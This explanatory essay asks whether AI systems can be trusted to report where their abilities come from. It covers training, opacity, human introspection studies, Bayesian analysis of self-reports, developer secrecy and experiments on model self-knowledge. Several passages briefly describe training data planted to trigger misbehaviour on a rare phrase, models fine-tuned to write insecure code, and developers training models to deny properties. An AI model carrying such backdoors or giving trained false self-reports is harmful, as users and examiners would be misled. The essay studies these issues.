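# Whether an AI system can be trusted to explain where its abilities come from, and how a developer's secrecy affects trust

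## What it means to explain where an AI system's abilities come from

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, one small piece at a time, how the text is likely to continue. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots and research tools on these models, and people use the tools to write proofs, software and scientific analyses. Because the tools accept ordinary language, users can also ask them about the work the tools do. Whether to believe the answers is a question for computer science, but also for philosophy, law and psychology, because the companies often keep secret the facts needed to check the answers.

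Suppose a mathematician receives a proof from an AI system and asks, "How did you find this?" She may want a production account, which explains how this particular proof came about, including what the prompt contained, which approaches failed, whether the system searched the web or ran code, and whether a person steered it. Or she may want a provenance account, which explains what enabled the system to prove such things at all. This has to cover the texts in its training data, the training methods, any other models whose outputs went into it, and the people who guided it. A detailed production account can leave the system's provenance unclear. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which announced a proof about the equations of fluid motion, OpenAI gives the number of AI agents it used and the hours they ran, but acknowledges that it "cannot rule out", though it thinks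 this unlikely, that data from two other researchers' use of its products helped improve its models.

A paper is part of how the system produced the proof if the system opened it during the session, and part of the system's provenance if it was in the training data. Someone who sees only the finished proof may be unable to tell which of these happened, if either. The answer affects who deserves credit. It also affects what to expect next, because a system whose training data included the solution may fail on a similar problem that a system with a more general skill would solve.

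Accounts of where a model's abilities come from also vary in how much they claim. Some only list everything that went into the model, which a developer with good records could in principle do. Others make causal claims, such as that a certain body of text gave the model its skill at proofs. This means roughly that the model would have lacked the skill, or had less of it, without that text. Even a complete list of what went into the model does not establish such a claim.

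### How developers make a language model

The model itself is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. A large model has billions of weights or more, and they initially contain no knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers turn this untrained network into a product.

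Developers first collect and filter an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training they run this material through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network predicts the next piece of a text, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the error shrinks. For each weight the basic rule is short:

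new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The result is a base model with broad knowledge that hasn't yet been trained to behave in a particular way. Developers then shape it through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for desirable outputs. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers may also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, so its abilities come partly from the other model's training. Finally, they connect the model to search, memory and other software, so some abilities belong to the whole system and would disappear if these tools were removed.

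None of these steps stores a record of the training in the model. Each adjustment overwrites the previous value of a weight, so nobody can recover the separate adjustments from the final value, just as nobody can work out individual deposits from a bank balance. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data word for word, but the weights contain no accompanying record of the passage's source, the date of training or the skills it helped to form. A running model computes with its weights but doesn't receive them as input, which consists of text. Any log of the training is in the developer's files.

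Even that log would not be enough to settle the causal question. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use the term learning opacity for our failure to understand how a network's weights develop during training. Even designers with full access to the process lack this understanding. Stein and Raidl trace the opacity to three properties of training. The course of training can depend heavily on the initial weights. Training involves feedback, since each adjustment starts from the state left by earlier ones. It is also sensitive to the training data, which play the role that the environment plays for a natural system. The effect of one document may therefore depend on what the network had already learned, so the question of what that document contributed may have no answer apart from the rest of the run. Stein and Raidl analyse only fairly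 simple networks that learn from labelled examples, but language models are also trained by gradient-based adjustment.

### What a model can draw on when it describes itself

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, define self-reports as a model's statements about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour. If the weights hold no readable history, a self-report about where the model's abilities come from must draw on another source, and its value depends on what that source is.

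A model can get information about itself from the text in front of it. Developers usually begin a conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps begin every conversation with one, partly to supply current information about Anthropic's models and products. The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.8 includes the model's name and a list of related models. Another prompt describes recent events connected with export controls and states that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Such information can be true, but it comes from the developer, so a user who gets it from the chatbot and then reads it on the company's website still has only one source. Outsiders cannot always tell when a model is repeating its instructions. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt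 for current models, but only some chats use that version, and the programmer Simon Willison has noted that the published text leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools.

The text available to the model also includes the session so far, with search results, tool outputs and often the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. This gives the model something like a working record to consult when it explains how it produced an answer (a production account). The record may be incomplete, and the reasoning text may not name the factors that led to the answer. An explanation is called faithful if it names those factors and plausible if it merely sounds right. When the model explains where its abilities came from (a provenance account), it has no such record to consult unless someone puts one into the conversation.

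A second place is the training text, which contains much writing about language models. In March 2023 a user asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, where its dataset came from, and the answer listed Gmail among the sources. Google denied it. Willison (2023), in *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, explained the answer as a likely continuation of the sentence, since a reader would expect a list of Google products after the words "Google's internal data". He added that training text must be older than the model trained on it, so ChatGPT could describe its predecessor GPT-3, about which people had been writing for years, far better than it could describe itself. That argument is strong for pre-training but weaker for later training, since a developer can write documents about a new model and add them during fine-tuning. To settle the dispute over Bard's answer, Willison relied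 on Google's denial, a paper in which Google had broken down the training data of the underlying model, and his own view of what a company in Google's position would risk, rather than on further questions to Bard.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model specific answers about itself. A developer might train it to name its maker, to decline questions about its data, or to deny having some property. The model's answer is then true if the developer chose a true one. Human raters can reward replies that sound modest and informed, but they seldom know what was in the training data and so cannot reward accuracy about it. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) raises a similar worry about whether training distorts what models report about their own states.

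The last and least certain candidate is that a model might have some access to its internal states, meaning the patterns of activity in the network while it runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts this access as privileged if an outside observer with the same data on the model's behaviour would lack it. Fluent talk about inner life is no sign of such access because, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can imitate the many people who describe their thoughts in its training text.

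Privileged access, if it exists, would be access to a model's present state. A person can notice that she knows the capital of Mongolia without knowing where she learned it, and a model that could detect its own skill in algebra would similarly not know which textbooks produced it. Internal states could carry information about origin only where training left a mark specific enough to identify its cause, such as a habit that one batch of fine-tuning examples produced. Instructions, training documents and trained answers can contain much more information about origin, including the names of datasets, but only what somebody knew and chose to include.

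### Who is placed to know

Two parties besides the system can give evidence about its origins, and their positions differ considerably. One is the developer. Bengio and colleagues write that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal tests. With enough money, they can also train a comparable model without some of the data and see whether the ability disappears, which is a very direct test of whether that data caused it. But a developer is a large organisation that may have bought data, built on another company's model or removed the names from user records, and the employee who answers a question may not know what data a colleague's filter let through. A company facing a claim over copyright or credit also has a reason to prefer some answers to others.

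An outside examiner, such as an academic, an auditor or a regulator, has less at stake but usually has much less evidence to examine. She can question the system, test and statistically analyze its outputs, and study its weights if the developer has released them. She cannot ordinarily repeat the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, and the most capable systems may be used only inside the companies that made them. Her independence is most useful when the developer gives her records to check.

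### Two kinds of opacity

People call AI systems opaque for two reasons, complexity and secrecy. A system is opaque through complexity when nobody can follow its workings, even though they are open to inspection. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because a model spreads its representations across very many units. A system is opaque through secrecy when somebody knows how it was made or used but does not say. The two problems need different remedies, because disclosure ends secrecy but does not make a system less complex.

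*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same system can be opaque to one party and clear to another. It gives the example of a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons, and calls this shallow opacity. Secrecy about training data is opacity of the same kind, and some of the motives for it are respectable. Bengio and colleagues mention intellectual property, competitive advantage and security, but add that nondisclosure can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

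In practice, technical inscrutability can become an excuse for secrecy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which is about institutions that use algorithms to make decisions about people, argues that inscrutability gives these institutions cover for withholding things outsiders could easily understand, such as the system's objectives and input data. It also predicts that they will overstate the harm disclosure would do, and warns that designers may choose an opaque system where a transparent one would work nearly as well. The argument also applies to language models. Nobody fully understands how these models work, but that doesn't answer whether a given set of documents was in the training data. It helps to ask whether somebody already has the facts that would answer the question. Sometimes nobody does for a third reason, which is that no record was kept.

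### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to expect that a system or a company will get things right or tell the truth. Reliance means acting on a system's output, and overreliance means acting on an output that is wrong. An engineer may use a design produced by an AI system after testing it thoroughly, while trusting neither the system nor its maker. A patient may tell an interviewer that he trusts a medical chatbot and then ignore its advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system or developer and doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. A system is trustworthy for a task if it does the task well and dependably. A developer is a trustworthy source on its models if its statements about them are accurate and leave out nothing that matters.

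When an AI system produces a proof, a reader may have excellent grounds for accepting the proof but none for accepting the system's account of how it found it or the company's statement about the training data. A developer's secrecy does not affect whether the proof is correct, but it does deprive readers of evidence about where the system's abilities came from. That evidence is one way to judge how the system will do on problems where its output is harder to check.

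### What each kind of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can show whether it is ever reasonable to rely on a system that nobody can explain, and under what conditions, but it cannot show that a particular account of a system's origins is true. Testing such an account requires cases with a known answer. Experimenters can create these by training a model in a particular way, or planting a hint in its prompt, and then comparing what the model reports with what they did. These experiments can establish whether a self-report is right in the conditions tested. Applying the result to a commercial model with a secret history requires assuming that the commercial model and the tested model are alike in the relevant respects.

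Membership inference examines an ability's origin from outside the system, by testing statistically whether a given text was in the training data. It can give evidence that the text was present, with some rate of error, but a text can be present without having contributed to the ability. Case reports from 2026 record who claimed what, when, and which questions went unanswered, but they cover too few disputes to show how often such accounts are false. Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, usually in the language Lean, can establish that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, but not whether the proof was original or copied.

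Disclosure documents show what a developer was willing to state, and law shows what it had to state, but neither establishes that the statement is accurate unless someone with access has checked it. Studies of users measure how explanations and secrecy change what people do, including how often they follow a wrong answer. Because a persuasive explanation may raise reliance without being faithful, these studies can show how an explanation of an AI system's abilities affects users, but other methods are needed to test whether it is true.

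## Arguments about relying on what nobody can explain

Before large language models existed, philosophers were already debating whether to rely on computation that nobody can follow. Their usual example was the computer simulation, a program that models how a storm or an epidemic might develop, using far more arithmetic than a person could check. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) argued that such programs push people away from the centre of science. He wrote that machines are now better authorities than people in a growing number of fields, so people must find a way to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

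### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the steps that are relevant, roughly, to whether she should believe the result. He calls it essentially opaque to her if no being of her kind could know them all. Which steps are relevant varies from person to person, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds trivial. Most simulations are essentially opaque to people because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. Large language models are essentially opaque too, since they perform billions of arithmetic operations for each small piece of text they write.

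The weaker definition also covers some secrets. A user who does not know what was in a model's training data may be missing information relevant to what she should believe. But secrecy alone cannot make a process essentially opaque, because the developer could tell her what was in the data.

Humphreys attributes essential opacity to human limits. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources. *Opacity thought through* instead defines opacity by degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits language models because a developer's training log could make a model's abilities somewhat easier to understand without making them clear.

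### Reliability without insight

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that a belief can be justified even if nobody can check its justification step by step. If such a check were required, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their simulations. The argument draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a dependable espresso machine, because a good cup from it makes the next good cup more likely, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek's version for software, computational reliabilism, holds that a researcher may believe a simulation's result without following the calculation if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

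Durán and Formanek also ask for more than Goldman, whose theory does not require a person to know why a process is reliable. They expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge reliability. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for example, may start from random positions. If the random number generator is faulty, the results are worthless however well everything else works. Reliability therefore depends on a chain of other reliable processes, and they acknowledge that they cannot say where the chain ends.

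Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability. They treat the first, verification and validation, as the strongest. Verification checks the program against the mathematics it should carry out, and validation checks its results against measurements of the world. The second, robustness analysis, looks for results that differently built models share. In one of their examples, researchers simulated an epidemic in Italy with two models, one representing individual people and the other representing populations linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population model had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill, so the comparison supports the predicted timing better than the predicted size. The third source is the history of a method's successes and failures. The fourth is the judgement of experts, which Durán and Formanek consider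 rather weak by itself.

Durán and Formanek think that much of their argument extends to other uses of computers, provided that suitable methods for establishing reliability exist. Validation carries over well to language models, since testers can compare a model's answers with known ones. Verification is harder to apply, because although engineers can check the software that runs the network, nobody has a mathematical definition of the right answer to an arbitrary question against which to check the weights. Agreement between two models is good evidence only if they are unlikely to share their mistakes. They may well share them if they learned from much the same text or if one learned from the other's outputs, so judging the strength of this evidence requires knowing something about where the models came from.

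Computational reliabilism also depends on somebody having seen the system's track record. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the people who answer for a computational system, and the public it affects, must assess whether it is trustworthy rather than assume its results are correct, because an error may have serious moral and legal consequences. If a developer publishes the successes and keeps the failures private, these people see a misleading sample. Secrecy then damages the evidence that was supposed to let them trust the system without understanding how it works.

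### Problems outside the record

If a system has answered 300 test questions without an error, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such questions is below about 1%. The calculation assumes that future questions come from the same source as the tests, so it provides no figure for questions of another kind. Goldman's theory has the same limit, because it implies only that a process which is reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one. Durán and Formanek concede that researchers may introduce unreliability when they apply a method with a good history in one domain to a completely different one.

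Physics gives the user of a weather simulation some guidance about which situations are similar, but the user of a language model has much less guidance. Two algebra problems may look alike to her even though only one has a solution in the training data. Under computational reliabilism, she doesn't need to understand how the model computes, but she still needs to know what the model's track record covers, which depends partly on what was in the training data.

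A reliabilist can answer that testers should write new problems after training ends. If the model solves them, its ability extends beyond stored answers, and nobody needs to see the training data to know this. This is a good reply where testers can write new problems and mark the answers. It is weaker for research, where people most want help with questions nobody has answered, and where the next question may be unlike any in the test. Users then need a way to check the particular output, as a computer can check a formal proof, or a reason to think the ability is general.

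A success rate also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A system that recommends drug doses may be right 999 times in 1,000 and kill the remaining patient. This is a reason to consider how much harm errors do as well as how often they occur, but it doesn't make records useless.

### The comparison with human testimony

People rely on one another without knowing exactly how other people think. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, points out that self-knowledge is also opaque in Humphreys's sense, since many processes in a person's brain are inaccessible to that person. One could therefore argue that if we believe a colleague who explains how she reached a result, although she may be wrong about her own thinking, it seems unfair to dismiss an AI system's explanation just because the system may be wrong about itself.

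Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport the causes of what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said it had helped and denied that the swinging cord had.

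In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for their reasons often judge which cause would be plausible instead of observing their own thinking. In a study of 152 students that supports this, some read an extract from a novel and others read it with certain descriptions cut. The descriptions made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional effect, but students who had read them said the descriptions had increased it, and students who had not read them predicted the same. The students who had read the descriptions were therefore no more accurate than those who guessed. A language model can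 make such guesses too, because its training text contains many human explanations.

These results do not show that people are always wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose their situations largely because they expected people to get the causes wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she felt each pair and settled on the last without knowing that its position influenced her. A production account and a provenance account differ in a similar way.

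More recent work finds considerable self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or plot. The participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues estimated the true weights from the choices and compared them with what people had reported. The average correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other participants saw all of a person's choices and earned money for guessing the weights accurately, but they did worse than the person who had chosen. This is evidence of privileged access, though the conditions were favourable because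 the experimenters had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

Choice blindness is a more dramatic case, but its meaning is now disputed. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They failed to point out 87% of the swaps at the time, and many explained a choice they had not made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that such explanations did not differ significantly from explanations of real choices in features such as certainty and emotion.

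Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran a version on a computer with 41 participants, showing each picture for five seconds. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards they correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and their pupils had widened at swapped pictures even when they raised no objection. Of the ten participants who never objected, nine said they had taken the swaps for part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen. The study shows that a false explanation can come from someone who knows better and is going along with what the situation seems to require. It doesn't prove that the original participants noticed, because it gave people more time than a card trick does.

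However, people trust human testimony without requiring perfect introspection. Listeners share the speaker's makeup, so they have a rough sense of what a person can know about herself. They will believe a colleague who says he used a calculator, but may doubt his explanation of why he prefers one face to another. Over the years they also learn who tends to be right. A scientist who lies about a discovery risks her career, and a witness who lies in court risks prison. People also do not usually depend on a scientist's word for where her abilities came from, because they can consult her teachers, degrees and dated notebooks.

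An AI system has some of this support. Its track record on outputs may be better than any person's, because testers can put thousands of questions to identical copies. But a good record at proofs is no evidence that the system describes its training accurately, and a record on that subject is hard to build while the developer keeps the true answers secret. Any track record also applies to only one version of a model, which the developer may soon replace. A model shares little of people's makeup, however human its explanations sound. If it makes a false statement, the developer rather than the model faces the penalties, such as losing customers or a lawsuit.

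The comparison with people therefore supports relying on an AI system's outputs where its track record is good, but it gives much less support to believing what the system says about where its abilities come from.

### How much a self-report should change a belief

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what such a self-report is worth. Write *q* for the probability of a claim before the evidence arrives. Then:

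probability after = (*q* × chance of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ [(*q* × chance if true) + ((1 − *q*) × chance if false)]

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A reader thinks it 50% likely that a system reached a result independently rather than by adapting someone else's work. She asks, and it answers, "I worked it out myself." If the system gives this answer 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, the probability that it worked independently rises to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. She has learned almost nothing from the answer, because the system gives it nearly as often when it is false as when it is true.

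Now suppose she obtains a complete record of the session and the training data, and nobody can find the earlier work in it. If this would happen 90% of the time when the result was independent and 10% of the time when it was not, then, starting again from 50%, the probability of independence rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The record is stronger evidence than the self-report because it is nine times as likely if the result was independent, while the self-report is barely more likely.

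An admission would be more informative than the claim of independence. If the system's only other answer is "I adapted existing work", it gives that answer in 5% of cases where the result was independent and 10% of cases where it was not, so the answer lowers the probability of independence from 50% to 33%. A developer could make the claim of independence more informative by training the system to admit when it has adapted existing work. If the system falsely claimed independence in only 20% of those cases, its claim would raise the probability to about 83%. However, somebody would have to test the system on cases where the truth is known to justify such a figure.

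### When to rely, and when origin matters

How probable is probable enough depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that relying will turn out well. Relying beats not relying when

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × loss

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than loss ÷ (benefit + loss). If the loss from a mistake equals the benefit of being right, *p* must exceed 0.5. If the loss is nine times the benefit, it must exceed 0.9. An editor who would lose nine times as much by wrongly announcing an independent discovery as she would gain by rightly announcing one should ignore the self-report at 51%. Even the record, at exactly 90%, only brings her to the point where the two options are equally good.

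Most users are relying on an output rather than announcing a discovery, so their *p* is the probability that the output is right. Knowing where an ability comes from matters to them if it would move *p* across the threshold. Suppose a company is considering a system that solved 90% of a published set of problems. If the system has a general skill, the company expects it to solve 90% of the company's own problems. If the published answers were in the training data, the company expects only 40%. It considers the two explanations equally likely, so *p* is 65%. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 75%, and the company should not rely on the system. Good evidence that the answers were not in the training data would raise *p* to 90% and reverse the decision. If the developer keeps the training data secret, the company may therefore reject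 a system that is good enough. But if a wrong answer did only a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold would be 20%, and the company should rely on the system whichever explanation is true.

Sometimes origin hardly affects *p*, as with a proof that a computer has checked. But even when the output is correct, origin may matter a great deal to a mathematician who deserves credit for the idea, and to people whose manuscripts or conversations a company used for training without their consent.

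Hidden defects do make outputs less dependable, but only in cases nobody has tested. For example, someone may have planted text in the training data that makes a model misbehave when a rare phrase appears. Tests that never include the phrase will give an estimate of *p* that is too high for a user who encounters it. A list of data sources cannot prove that a model is free of such defects, but it can help examiners decide which sources to suspect and what to test for.

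### What a developer's silence reveals

Economists have a well-known argument for treating silence about such things as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed it in 1981, in work on what sellers tell buyers about the quality of their goods. The argument assumes that every seller knows the quality of its goods, disclosure is free, buyers can check whatever a seller discloses, and buyers know all this. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every seller keeps silent, buyers will assume the average, 50. Sellers above 50 then gain by disclosing. Once they do, the silent sellers average 25, so those between 25 and 50 also gain by disclosing. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain, so buyers are right to assume the worst about any seller who keeps silent.

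The same argument applies to an AI developer if quality is replaced by how good its account of its model's origins would look to users. If the developer could prove, with no downside, that a disputed manuscript was not in its training data, it would presumably do so, and its refusal suggests that the manuscript was there. This reasoning requires a statement that others can check, because a developer that had trained on the manuscript could deny it as easily as one that had not. An unsupported denial therefore has the same weakness as the system's claim to have worked the answer out alone.

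Disclosure usually has a downside for the developer, however. Suppose each developer would lose 20 points on the same scale by revealing how it made its model, because rivals could copy its methods. A developer at 40 would be left with 20 if it disclosed. If everyone below 40 keeps silent, users assume that the silent developers average 20, so the developer at 40 gains nothing by disclosing. Only developers above 40 disclose. Silence is still a bad sign, but the silent group now includes fairly good developers as well as poor ones. If disclosing meant losing 50 points, no developer would gain by it, and users would learn nothing from a developer's silence.

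Security concerns can have a similar effect. A developer may refuse to describe how it filters its training data because an attacker could use the description to get harmful text past the filter. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all developers have a clean history, that the other half always keep silent, and that 60% of the clean ones keep silent for security reasons. A developer's silence then lowers the probability that its history is clean from 50% to 37.5%. If no clean developer had a security reason to keep silent, silence would lower the probability to zero.

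The argument also depends on the developer knowing the answer. A developer that kept poor records cannot show that it did nothing wrong, so it will look the same as one with something to hide. It also depends on the audience drawing the right conclusion from silence, and psychologists and economists can test by experiment whether people do.

Trade secrets are a believable reason for not publishing a complete list of training data. They are a much weaker reason for refusing to let an independent examiner, bound to confidentiality, search the data for one manuscript. A refusal has fewer innocent explanations when the question is narrower and the way of answering it is safer, provided the developer has kept the records.

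## Experiments on what models know about themselves and their training

Users can still question a system when its developer keeps its records secret. To test how accurate the answers are, experimenters have asked models about facts that the experimenters already knew or could measure, such as who made the models, how they usually behave and what preferences they acquired in training. These facts stay the same across conversations, unlike a model's reasons for giving a particular answer.

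### Models that name the wrong maker

Models sometimes get even basic facts about their origin wrong, such as which company made them. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected examples in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to confirm that OpenAI had developed it. Google's Bard, questioned in Chinese, claimed to be a product of the Chinese company Baidu and denied that Google had made it. OpenAI's GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3. Li and colleagues also put questions such as "Who are you?" to 27 models, and seven (26%) gave confused answers about their identity. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

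Error rates can be much higher when the questioner tries to confuse the model. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models with questions hidden in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and pressed a model up to three more times if it evaded the question. The share of conversations in which a model claimed a wrong identity outright ranged from 0% to 82% (MiniMax-M2.5). Krishna and Jain chose indirect questions because they assumed that models handle direct ones well enough, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

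The rates also differed greatly between versions of the same model. Qwen Plus fell from 74% in version 3.5 to 14% in version 3.6, and Kimi fell from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6. Krishna and Jain suggest, but have not confirmed, that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly on who they are. If so, the newer versions name their makers correctly because the developers taught them the answer. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) similarly think that when GPT-4o correctly says it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, it is probably repeating its fine-tuning data or its prompt.

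Models may give the wrong name for several reasons. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot calls itself ChatGPT, so a model trained on ordinary web text may learn that this is how chatbots answer. iFlytek gave a similar explanation for Spark, saying it had learned from widely used datasets containing links to OpenAI. Krishna and Jain suspect distillation, which might pass one model's descriptions of itself to another along with its skills. Or perhaps nobody told the model its name. A company's own app may supply the name in the system prompt, but Krishna and Jain reached the models through a service for programmers, and in some of their tests the only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

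Any of these explanations could account for a model giving the wrong name. Li and colleagues compared the outputs of different models and found that each usually had its own statistical pattern. They concluded that the confused models were making up an identity and were not copies of the models they named. This is good evidence against the charge that a company merely relabelled someone else's model. It is weaker evidence against distillation, because a model that learned partly from another's answers could still write quite differently. To find out whether distillation took place, investigators need the developer's records or statistical tests designed to detect it.

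### Habits and preferences that experimenters trained in

Models do better when asked about a habit that experimenters have recently given them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as taking risky gambles, without describing the habit in words. The models could then describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller but certain one. Another learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned to steer a conversation until the other person said a secret word, either "ring" or "spring".

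Bozoukov and colleagues then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and measured the share of replies that showed awareness of the habit. It was 100% for the gambles, 85% for the code, and 66% and 56% for the two secret words.

These replies may be accurate without the model having inspected itself. Bozoukov and colleagues also made a steering vector for each habit, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights. They trained one kind of vector only to make the example answers more likely, such as choosing the risky gamble. With this vector, the share of aware replies was 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%, about the same as after fine-tuning. So a vector trained only to make risky choices more likely also made the model say that it liked risk. When they applied the vector for gambles to the questions about code, or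 the reverse, the share was only 10% to 22%. The models therefore seem to have a separate self-description for each habit, with no sign of a general ability to examine themselves.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detailed self-knowledge. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one a different type of decision. The two options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, and the decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

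score = (weight 1 × value 1) + (weight 2 × value 2) + … + (weight 5 × value 5)

Macbeth might therefore want a small flat with low ceilings, which nobody could guess from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, but never showed them the weights. They then had the models make new choices, calculated the weights behind those choices, and asked the models in separate conversations what weights they were using. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models were not just guessing what people usually like.

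Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for decision-makers whose weights had not appeared in those examples. That is in the range Morris and colleagues found in people. However, Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. They allow that the training that instilled these preferences may also have given the models a tendency to describe them correctly, and the steering vectors show how easily that can happen.

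### Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to facts about itself by comparing how well it and a second model could predict its behaviour. For example, they asked a model to imagine being given an unfinished sentence such as "Near the summits of Mount", and to give the second letter of what it would write next. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They fine-tuned the first model on correct answers about its own behaviour, and the second on the same number of correct answers about the first model's behaviour. Without privileged access, the first model should not have consistently predicted its own behaviour better than the second did.

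Each model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. On tasks that were not in the training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, while Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Giving the outside model more than 10,000 examples hardly improved its predictions. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from a different model, without telling it what had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

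*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the advantage could come from differences in the two models' training data or in what they learn easily, rather than from introspection. By reversing the roles, Binder and colleagues showed that general ability doesn't explain the advantage, but each model may still find its own pattern of answers easier to learn.

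The advantage was also limited to simple tasks. The models could not beat a simple guess when asked to predict the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a character in their story. Llama was right 74.5% of the time when predicting whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior slightly better, at 76.5%.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) introduces a benchmark with nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. Some ask whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer. Others ask how likely the model is to be right or how often its output would have a certain feature. A model gets credit only for doing better than a simple rule based on its overall record. For instance, if edits change a model's answers 5% of the time, the model would be right 95%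 of the time by always predicting no change. Current models score above zero but far below the maximum.

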